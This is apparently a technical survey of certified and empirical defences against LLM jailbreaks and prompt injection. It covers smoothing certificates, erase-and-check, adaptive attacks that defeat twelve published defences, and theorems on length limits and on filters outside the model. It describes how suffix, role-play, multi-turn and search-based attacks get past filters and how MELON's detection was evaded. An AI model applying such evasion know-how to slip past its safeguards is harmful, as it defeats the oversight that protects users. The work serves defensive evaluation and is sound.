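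Newer methods try to certify larger or more realistic sets of input changes. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) argues that counting changed tokens is too crude because it treats a near-synonym and an unrelated word as equally large changes. The method keeps a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate covers attacks that stay within limits on both the number of changed tokens and how far they move in embedding space. To handle suffixes, the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix up to a fixed maximum length amounts to replacing the padding.

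This distinguishes small changes from large ones, but attackers have no reason to prefer small ones. A GCG suffix can contain any token in the vocabulary, so the distinction helps against such an attack only if the certified distance from the dummy token is large enough to include whichever token the attacker picks.

*CluCERT*, the clustering method of Wang and colleagues, certifies ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions. On short film reviews, its certificates covered an average of 1.58 substituted words. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the reported attacks are misspellings and word swaps against sentiment and news classification, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

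The certificate applies to a shortened version of the prompt. A language model ranks the prompt's words by importance and discards the less important ones, and the method computes the radius for what remains. If an attacker changes one word of the prompt, the ranking may change, and several other words may enter or leave the shortened version. A radius of one word in the shortened version therefore doesn't guarantee a radius of one word in the prompt.

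The method of Cheng and colleagues addresses jailbreaks directly by certifying whether Llama-3-8B refuses or complies. It hides a random part of the user's text from the model, leaves the service's own instructions intact, and repeats this many times before taking a vote. The researchers trained the model on prompts with gaps to help it cope with missing words. In their tests, the GCG attack succeeded 84.2 percent of the time against the ordinary model and 1.2 percent when the defence kept 70 percent of the user's tokens.

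For that setting they report an average certified radius of 14.6 changed tokens, far above the figures of Chen and colleagues. The paper's own proof does not support this number. Let ρ be the probability that the kept tokens include none of the attacker's changes. The theorem requires the winning label's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof shows that it must exceed 2 − 2ρ. With 70 percent of tokens kept, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but it cannot exceed 1. The method therefore cannot certify robustness to even one changed token at this setting.

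Even the weaker condition could not produce 14.6, because it would allow at most 7 tokens with 100,000 samples that all agree. Hiding more of the text helps the proof. If the method keeps only 10 percent of the tokens, the correct condition can certify up to 6 changes, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falls from about 68 percent to 34 percent. The low success rate of GCG is still an interesting test result, but it is evidence only about the attacks that the researchers tried.

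### The filter's label and the model's answer

A certified filter gives no guarantee about what the chatbot writes once a request gets past it. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify the model itself, and both have problems.

Many attacks, including GCG, are designed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". One approach is to prove that the model will not produce this word. This would stop those attacks, but an attacker could aim for a different opening.

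A more general method judges whole answers. The service would send altered copies of the prompt to the model, and a judge would mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The knapsack bound applies unchanged, with the share of safe answers in place of the share of flagged copies. But with a quarter of the tokens masked and two tokens replaced, the bound cannot exceed 0.25^2, or about 6 percent. That can be enough for a filter, which can block a prompt when only a tiny share of its copies is flagged. But if the bound is on safe answers, even its highest possible value means that up to 94 percent of answers could be harmful.

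Chen and colleagues therefore certify only the filter in their experiments. The present bound must hold for every possible function, so a better bound for answers would need to use some known property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. SmoothLLM gives high probabilities for answers, but only by making assumptions about how attacks behave. It also relies on a classifier to recognise a jailbreak, so a harmful answer that the classifier misses counts as a successful defence.

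## Checking whether real jailbreaks fall inside the certified set

Certificates for safety filters help only if attackers' prompts differ from a plain harmful request by only a few added or replaced tokens. Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to measure jailbreaks by their distance from a starting prompt.

### The missing starting point

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compare jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers. The right label for a picture depends on the picture. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it has made no mistake. This is why a ball around the original makes sense for images. For a photograph x, the requirement is

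label(x') = label(x), for every x' within ε of x.

A chatbot's developers want something else. The model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types:

answer(p) is not harmful, for every prompt p.

The second requirement contains no original prompt x and no distance bound ε, so any prompt that produces the instructions is a successful attack, even if it resembles no earlier prompt.

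Without a ball that bounds the allowed perturbations, researchers have no common scale for comparing defences and must decide case by case which attacks count. For example, a user can ask a model to repeat harmful text they just supplied. The output is harmful, but the attack reveals no new weakness, and no agreed rule excludes it. "Harmful" has no formal definition either. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would be a trivial attack, but retraining a chatbot can help someone who wants a dangerous recipe and doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities.

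Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to specify what a chatbot must withhold, because a user can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless one by one. This answers the argument that a fixed requirement makes the problem easier, since a chatbot never has to give bomb instructions, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others.

### A harmful request as the centre

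Kumar and colleagues found a starting point by certifying the filter instead of the chatbot. For a filter, the correct label does depend on the request, and a request for bomb instructions usually remains one when someone appends gibberish. For a harmful request P, they define the set

{P + α : α has at most l tokens}.

The suffix α can be conspicuous and longer than the request itself, so the set is defined by the form of the attack and doesn't depend on what people would notice. Erase-and-check rules out every attack of that form up to the stated length.

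*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm balls for images. Like Carlini and colleagues, it treats robustness inside the ball as a minimum requirement, and it adds that proofs can end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence.

Certificates also let researchers compare models without running attacks. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares two models that carry a state from step to step, as a control system does. One is constrained so that the influence of earlier states fades, as it does with the factor of 0.8 in the room example. At a radius of 0.001, the researchers could certify 25.7 percent of examples for the constrained model and 0.3 percent for the other.

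Rando and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend well-defined problems for scientific work and mention jailbreaks restricted to fixed-length prefixes as a possible example. They argue that if researchers can't solve these, there is little hope for the general problem.

The reply works only while the harmful request is still in the prompt. If an attacker rewords the request, the new wording becomes a new centre, and the certificate helps only if the filter flags that wording by itself. If the attacker splits a harmful project into harmless questions, there is no centre, because a correct filter should pass each question.

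Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that a certificate does not indicate whether an input has already been attacked, because attacked inputs can have certified radii too. Erase-and-check avoids much of this problem because it guarantees that any prompt it passes is not a flagged request followed by at most d extra tokens.

Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect words like "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections. They did not measure this effect, but it is plausible when most attacks lie outside the certified set.

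### Certified sizes and attack sizes

Several studies have measured how long jailbreaks are. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), plain forbidden questions averaged 15 tokens, while jailbreak prompts written by people averaged 677. The human-written method with the shortest prompts averaged 383. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreaks that people were already using, which averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), role-play prompts reached 1,026 tokens.

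For conversations, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured total tokens instead of prompt length in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research. ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards harmful content over several turns, used about 82,000 tokens per attempt, including the target's replies and the text of any helper models.

The table sets these sizes against the nearest certificates that researchers have tested. "Covered" assumes that the filter flags the plain request.

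| Attack family | What the attacker does | Size | Nearest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Adds tokens after the request | 20 tokens | Covered: up to 30 tokens at the end |
| Rewritten request | Has a language model reword the request | Up to every token of the request | Not covered: about 2 replaced tokens on average |
| Human-written template | Surrounds the request with text | 677 tokens on average, including the request | Not covered: one block of up to 30 tokens |
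| Role-play | Places the request in a story or gives the model a persona | Up to 1,026 tokens | Not covered: one block of up to 30 tokens |
| Long context | Adds large amounts of text | Up to the model's input limit | Not covered: one block of up to 30 tokens |
| Conversation over several turns | Spreads the request over messages | About 82,000 tokens in total for ActorBreaker | Not covered: these certificates apply to a single prompt |

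Only the optimised suffixes fit, and an attacker who knows that the filter erases at most 30 tokens can add 31.

Raising the limit is probably not enough to handle the human-written templates, even though many contain the request word for word. A filter could check every unbroken stretch of the prompt, including the request itself, but a prompt of 677 tokens has 229,503 such stretches. If each check had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a harmless prompt of that length would almost certainly trigger a false alarm. A long harmless text, such as a chapter of a crime novel, may also contain sentences that look like harmful requests when read alone.

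Rewritten requests can be short, but they change the part of the prompt that the certificate requires to stay the same. This form of attack is common in the research literature. Of the 34 published attacks that Xu and colleagues list, 23 work on the prompt as a whole, 8 on individual tokens and 3 on both. Two of the 8 token-level attacks reorder the request or alter its spacing or characters, so a suffix certificate doesn't cover them either. These are counts of published methods, and attackers may use some far more often than others.

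### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to detect whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection.

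Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient: the GCG algorithm, which they used only against RPO. In its original form, GCG makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find one 20-token suffix.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model proposes an attack, sees the result and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then favours the kinds of proposal that scored well.
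- Search: a language model revises earlier attempts, using feedback from the defended system and scores from a second model, for up to 800 queries.
- People: more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded at jailbreaking 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against RPO.

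The original papers had reported much better results, with attack success rates near zero in most of them. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, but the search attack reached 96 percent. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tried against both Data Sentinel and StruQ.

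*The Attacker Moves Second* also compares a standard, fixed attack with the search attack on the same AgentDojo tasks. The table gives success rates for two underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
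| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a new defence only with that attack on that model would measure perfect protection even if the defence did nothing.

Some defences helped. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, although Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rates for this model. PIGuard lowered the attack's success on Gemini from 100 to 71 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 percent.

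People did better than the search program. In each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them. Most individual submissions failed, so the number of attempts matters a great deal.

None of this refutes a certificate. Nasr and colleagues did not test erase-and-check, SmoothLLM or the smoothed filters, and their account of the 12 defences includes no limit on the length of an attack or the number of changed tokens. For several defences they followed the original test rules, which in StruQ's case let the attacker add text only to the data that the model was processing. That rule doesn't limit how much text the attacker can add. When developers claim robustness without stating a bound, a successful attack of any length within their test rules counts against the claim.

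MELON comes closest to an exception, because its paper has "provable defense" in the title. It runs an agent once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise what the agent has read. If both runs call the same tool, MELON treats the outside text as an attack. This assumes that hidden instructions will have the same effect in both runs, and it sets no limit on their size. The search attack found text that took effect only in the first run. It succeeded 76 percent of the time on the open model Llama 3.3 without any information about MELON, and 95 percent of the time with full information. SmoothLLM's certificate has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how an attack will behave.

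Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. Those defences limit the agent's actions instead of the attacker's text.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, all well behind the current leaders. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, uses the model's output probabilities to search for effective tokens. It succeeded at least 91 percent of the time on six of the models but at most 5 percent of the time on the other four (Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multi-turn attack ActorBreaker succeeded between 25 and 73 percent of the time on those four. They were therefore much more resistant to this form of token search than to gradual persuasion. If the pattern extends to suffix attacks in general,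 suffix certificates cover a type of attack that was already becoming less effective.

The review lists erase-and-check and SmoothLLM among 20 defences, but the researchers tested only five, and neither was included. They ran the five on two small open models and measured the share of each attack's successes that each defence removed. The best was Hidden State Guard, which examines the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. It removed at least 96 percent of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks. It removed only 32 percent on one model and 46 percent on the other for ActorBreaker, and 20 and 49 percent for requests translated into other languages.

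In Xu and colleagues' tests, Circuit Breakers cut LLM-Adaptive's successes by about 90 percent on both models, although Nasr and colleagues had defeated the same defence every time. Both teams used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues ran existing attack methods, while Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against Circuit Breakers.

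Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 250 prompts, 50 from each of five families. Another language model judged how many responses contained at least some harmful content:

| Attack family | Responses judged at least partly harmful |
|---|---|
| Disguised spelling, codes or other languages | 62.3% |
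| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 53.4% |
| Role-play | 14.0% |
| Commands to ignore safety rules | 8.0% |
| Direct request | 7.7% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. It rated only 7.1 percent of responses in the first family as fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman had also tried a simpler judge that looked for standard refusal phrases. It counted at least 80 refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. This error partly explains why attacks appeared to succeed 16.8 percent of the time on one version of Llama and 40.8 percent on another. With the language model as judge, the rates were 17.2 and 18.4 percent.

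Niloy and Rahaman also tested defences, using the simpler judge and 20 prompts per model. A reminder to refuse harmful requests reduced successful attacks on one model from 10 to 2. With so few prompts, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, even if the judge made no mistakes, and that rate would apply only to prompts like these. A similar reminder stopped almost none of the attacks by Chen and colleagues, who had full knowledge of it.

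### Checks before accepting a stated bound

A reviewer can test a claimed bound in the following ways.

1. Ask for the set in a form that a program can check. Given an original request and a new prompt, the program should report whether the new prompt is inside. This requires a way of splitting text into tokens, a list of permitted edits and a maximum number of edits. If the radius is a number such as 0.001, ask which changes to actual text it covers.

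2. Run that program on attacks that the developers did not choose, such as published jailbreaks, contest entries and the service's own logs. Multiply the share of attacks inside the set by the filter's detection rate on the original requests behind them. If 10 percent of attacks are inside and the filter catches 92 percent of those requests, the certificate guarantees that it will stop only 9.2 percent of all the attacks. This share can fall to zero if attackers learn about the defence and start rewording their requests.

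3. Look at the results for harmful examples separately. For the better model in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, the certified share at a radius of 0.001 was only 11.8 percent for toxic examples, less than half the overall figure.

4. Attack both sides of the boundary. A success inside the set means that the proof, one of its assumptions or the code is wrong. Outside the set, look for the smallest successful attack, which shows how much room there is for a larger certificate. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues encouraged this by paying $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

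5. Run every attack with the defence switched off as well, and give the attackers a full description of the defence. Include people among them.

6. Have people label a sample of the outputs, and make sure that the defence doesn't use the same judge as the test. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could reject every answer the judge considers unsafe and so get a perfect score by construction.

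7. Find out who can see the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use it to guide their search, so a service should not return it to users.

8. Compare the wording of the claim with the set. For erase-and-check with Llama 2, an accurate claim is that it flags 92 percent of AdvBench requests even when an attacker adds any suffix of up to 20 tokens. "Blocks 92 percent of jailbreaks" is a different claim, and the proof does not support it.

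## What theorems say about limiting prompts by length or by filtering

An operator never sees the original request behind a jailbreak, but can count a prompt's tokens and reject it if it is too long. Length is therefore one of the few bounds on text that an operator can enforce. Several theorems concern what such a limit would achieve and whether a filter outside the model could do better.

### Long prompts and rare behaviours

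Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a good one and a bad one. If α is the weight of the bad source before the model reads any prompt, the probability of a text is

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ is its probability under the bad source and P₊ its probability under the good one. A prompt that resembles the bad source's writing makes a bad continuation more likely. By Bayes' rule,

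new odds = old odds × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

Suppose the odds of the bad source start at 1 to 1,000,000, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. The odds are about 1 to 1,000 after 10 sentences, 1 to 1 after 20, and 1,000 to 1 after 30. If safety training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

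The theorem needs two further assumptions. The bad source must behave badly on average after every prompt, and its sentences must stay distinguishable from the good source's, by an average of at least β on a logarithmic scale. (When the odds double, β is 0.69.) Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score within ε of the bad source's guaranteed level, and its length in sentences is

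(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

In the example with ε = 0.1, this is about 25 sentences. In their proof, Wolf and colleagues draw the prompt from the bad source itself. Such prompts raise the log odds by at least β per sentence on average, so at least one of them must raise the log odds by at least that much.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 by training a copy of the model to be disagreeable and feeding the copy's sentences to the original, which began to turn disagreeable after about three. Across two behaviours, they roughly estimated the bad source's initial weight at between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, but each sentence multiplied its odds at least 150-fold. The copy only stands in for the bad source, because nobody knows how to extract one from a real model.

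Common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but such a prompt still exists. If the service generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the required length increases by ln(n)/β, which is ten sentences in the doubling example when n is 1,000. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

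Limiting prompt length protects a model only if there is a ceiling on how far any one sentence can shift the odds, and the theorem assumes only a minimum average shift. In the doubling example, a limit of 10 sentences keeps the odds near 1 to 1,000, which suggests that short prompts are fairly safe, and Wolf and colleagues write that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". But an attacker can search for a single sentence that shifts the odds a millionfold. The formula gives a length at which some attack works, and shorter attacks may work too. GCG's 20-token suffixes are about as long as one sentence.

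### What a short prompt can make a model write

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as a control input instead of a disturbance. They start with a fixed text and let someone place up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens makes the model produce, assuming the model always picks its most probable next token.

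They searched for such prompts on three open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, using passages from Wikipedia and outputs of a single token:

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% (one model) |

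These models are far out of date, and the figures are lower bounds. The model in the last row has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, so the search may have missed prompts that work for many of the remaining 54 percent. A low initial probability was poor protection even against very short prompts, because some of the tokens that the model ranked as least likely became the most likely after four prompt tokens or fewer.

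Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction for a single attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens. Some of the fixed text's contribution points away from the target output, and k prompt tokens can cancel at most k × γ of it. γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted size of a token's vector. If the part to cancel has size 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of up to five tokens can produce the target, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a longer prompt can.

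A length limit needs this kind of proof because the proof covers every short prompt, including those that no search has tried. However, a language model passes its input through dozens of layers with other calculations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave open the problem of extending the proof to whole models.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a later, less encouraging theorem: in networks built like GPT, every possible output has some input that produces it. This holds for all settings of the weights except a set so small that training has essentially no chance of reaching it.

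The reason is that each block of the network calculates a correction from a rescaled copy of its input and then adds the input back. Rescaling keeps the correction within limits. If the input is a single number x, the block returns x + c(x), where c(x) varies smoothly and stays between, say, −3 and 3. Then x = 97 gives at most 100 and x = 103 gives at least 100, so some value from 97 to 103 gives exactly 100. The same argument works for any other target.

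The inputs in this proof can be any lists of real numbers, however large, but a user can only type tokens, and each token has a fixed vector. In the example, an output of 100 requires an input near 100, and the vocabulary may have no token with a value near that. Jiang and Haghtalab add that their result does not show that anyone could find the input with a feasible amount of computation.

### Training on short suffixes

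Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests that carry adversarial suffixes, but generating long suffixes for training takes a lot of compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that defending against suffixes of length M requires training suffixes whose length grows only with √M. If attackers made their suffixes four times as long, the developer would only have to double the training length.

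They prove this for a much simpler system, a single attention layer without its usual non-linear step. It reads N numerical examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each by a limited amount. The bound on the trained system's average error contains a term proportional to

N² × M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. The attack's strength grows with M_test². Training shrinks the system's weights in proportion to M_train², and the error depends on the square of the weights, which produces the fourth power. Quadrupling M_test while doubling M_train leaves the term unchanged.

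This result concerns proportions, so it does not give the number of tokens a developer should train on. The bound also has terms that no amount of training removes. It applies to average error, so it does not guarantee that the system resists any particular suffix.

Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train on every model. This fits the theory but does not confirm the square root specifically, because other ratios that rise with attack length and fall with training length might correlate just as well. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 percent in every setting.

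For four suffix attacks that the training did not include, the correlation was weaker or absent on several models. In two cases this was mostly a good sign, because training had already cut the attacks' success to nearly zero. Training also stopped DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the jailbreak, was harder to stop. Training on 20-token suffixes cut its success from 84 to 42 percent on one model and from 71 to 25 percent on another, and training on 50-token suffixes did no better. PAIR doesn't work by adding a suffix, so there is little reason to expect longer training suffixes to help against it.

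### Filters outside the model

A filter usually has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, because otherwise it would add too much cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this difference can make the filter fail. Their main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a preset amount of computing, even with many processors running in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe that these puzzles exist but have not proved it.

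The theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts, runs significantly faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights. The filter must let ordinary harmless prompts through. For any sufficiently varied distribution of harmless prompts, there is a model and a distribution of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. The proof works because recognising the harmful prompts takes more computation than the filter can do but less than the model can.

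The order of "any" and "there is" matters because Ball and colleagues designed the model to respond to the special prompts. The theorem does not show that a particular chatbot on the market has this weakness. Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) that the model "may exhibit contrived behavior". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by describing the result as true of every system that relies on filters.

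Ball and colleagues reply that one such model is enough for their purpose. A regulator who imposes a filter without access to the model's weights needs one that works whatever the model contains, and the theorem rules that out. This argument is convincing for someone who distrusts the model's developer, but weaker for a company that filters prompts to its own model, because ordinary training may never produce the behaviour in the proof. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises this objection to related cryptographic results about hidden backdoors, then hypothesizes that standard safety training might produce similar concealment by itself.

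A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is an altered version and a matching definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell that version's harmful answers from its harmless ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a more general notation. The theorem matters only when harm is hard to judge from the answer itself. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem does not rule out blocking answers that a filter can easily recognise as harmful, such as bomb instructions.

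The authors conclude that filtering requires about as much computing as the model uses, and access to its weights and architecture. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also argues for inside access, on practical grounds, and proposes detecting harm from a model's internal states because outside filters cannot access them. But the theorems prove only that two kinds of outside filter fail in the worst case, namely prompt filters that are much faster than the model and answer filters, even those that use more computing than the model. They do not show that a filter with inside access would succeed. The backdoor results discussed in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* suggest that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours would defeat such a filter too.

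Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine this argument with Wolf and colleagues'. If safety training only makes harmful outputs less probable, their probability stays above zero, and a filter with limited computing power may miss some of them. In the paper's tests, harmful outputs became rarer as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero for every model. But the researchers identified harm by keywords, and if those keywords wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless answers, the measured rate will level off near 2 percent even behind a perfect filter. A probability above zero also need not matter in practice if it is small enough and attackers cannot raise it.

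### What a length limit can buy

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because an attacker can always add harmless text to the longest one to make a longer one. A length limit leaves only finitely many, but many of the prompts it excludes are padded copies of shorter ones that still work. The limit blocks every attack only if the shortest working attack is too long to fit within it.

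A very strict length limit makes it possible to check every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 two-token prompts, which a fast classifier could work through, but 10^15 three-token prompts. If the limit is high enough to allow a normal question, guaranteeing safety requires a proof about the model, and none of these theorems provides one for a whole language model.

A limit of 200 tokens would still exclude many known jailbreaks, including the average human-written template and attacks that fill the model's context. But it would admit most short rewordings and a plain request with a 20-token suffix. The first theorem of Ball and colleagues might also not apply to a service with this limit, because it requires harmless prompts to be varied, and very short prompts have limited variety. In that case, the theorem would not prove that filtering can fail for that service,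 but there would still be no proof that filtering works.

A length limit is more useful when combined with erase-and-check, whose guarantee otherwise covers only suffixes no longer than the number of tokens the filter erases. If the service accepts at most 50 tokens and the filter checks the prompt at every length from 50 tokens down to 1, the guarantee covers every accepted prompt that begins with a request the filter would flag by itself. This takes up to 50 filter runs per prompt, and an attacker can still try to reword the request so that the filter doesn't flag it.

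The limit has to apply to everything the model reads, because an attacker can get around a cap on each message by spreading the attack over many turns. Such a limit stops users from pasting in a contract or a long email thread. It restricts agents even more, since a single web page can run to thousands of tokens.

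## Treating a language model's errors as a bounded disturbance in a control loop

Control engineers who add a language model to a physical system can treat errors in its output as the disturbance w and try to bound them, rather than limit the text the model reads.

### A language model above a conventional controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey control systems that include a language model. In the design they favour, the model reads measurements, event logs and written instructions, and every few seconds or minutes it chooses settings for a conventional controller, such as a target temperature or a speed limit. The model never operates a valve or motor itself. The controller works at millisecond rates and keeps the system stable between calls to the model. LanguageMPC, for example, adjusts the parameters of a self-driving car's predictive controller.

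Guarantees weaken as the model controls the machine more directly. If the model writes controller code offline, engineers can verify the code before using it, and ordinary proofs apply. If it chooses settings during operation, safety depends on the underlying controller and on filters that check each setting. RT-2, which sends movement commands straight to a robot, has essentially no formal guarantee.

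For a model that chooses settings, Du and Chan write

applied value = ideal value + error,

and assume that

P(size of error > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The probability that the language model's error exceeds ε is at most β(ε). If the controller has Lipschitz constant L with respect to its settings, an error of size ε in those settings changes the control action by at most L × ε. This change acts on the system as an external disturbance. If the system is input-to-state stable, a bounded error can therefore move the state only a bounded distance.

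Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own L, β and schedule of calls. Their abstract lists hallucinations (confident but ungrounded outputs) as bounded disturbances, but they later write that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can be confident when it is wrong, so engineers cannot infer its error rate from its output probabilities. None of the methods in the survey provides the uniform bound the template needs. Du and Chan also found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

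### The template with numbers

The heated room from the first section follows x' = 0.8x + w and is safe while |x| is at most 6. Suppose a language model sets the heater's dial at each one-minute step, and L is 2. In calm weather, an error of 0.1 on the dial gives a push of 0.2. A room that starts within 1 degree of its target then stays there, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. If the weather also pushes by up to 1 degree, the total can reach 1.2, which is the largest push that is guaranteed to keep the room safe, so the dial error can't be allowed to exceed 0.1.

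This calculation requires every error to stay within 0.1. The model makes 1,440 calls a day. If each call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, the chance of a day without a larger error is 0.999^1440, or about 24 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the chance of a larger error on each call would have to be below about 1 in 143,000.

The value of β, 0.1, also does not indicate how large the rare errors are. In calm weather, an error of 1 moves a room at x = 1 to 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, which is harmless if the next call corrects the dial. But if the model sets the dial only every five minutes, the wrong setting remains and the room goes to 2.8, 4.24, 5.39 and 6.31, past its limit. This is why the bound in Du and Chan's template grows with the time between calls. A call that times out has the same effect, because the controller keeps the last setting it received.

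Engineers can guarantee a bound on the model's error by restricting the dial. If the software accepts only settings in a range 0.1 wide, and the ideal setting lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 0.1 whatever the model writes. However, the model can then change the room's eventual temperature by at most one degree, and someone else has to know roughly where the ideal setting is.

The Lipschitz step also requires errors that vary in size, as they do for a dial setting but not for a choice between "heat" and "cool", which is either right or wrong. Du and Chan include such operating modes among the settings a model may choose, and they note that the stability of systems in which a language model switches modes remains largely unanalysed. An agent that chooses between answering an email and deleting it faces the same kind of choice.

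### How an attacker makes a rare error certain

Measuring β on ordinary inputs gives an average over those inputs, which an attacker can invalidate just as they can invalidate a disturbance set learned from data. Probabilistic versions of stability theory have the same weakness. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023), for example, assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution.

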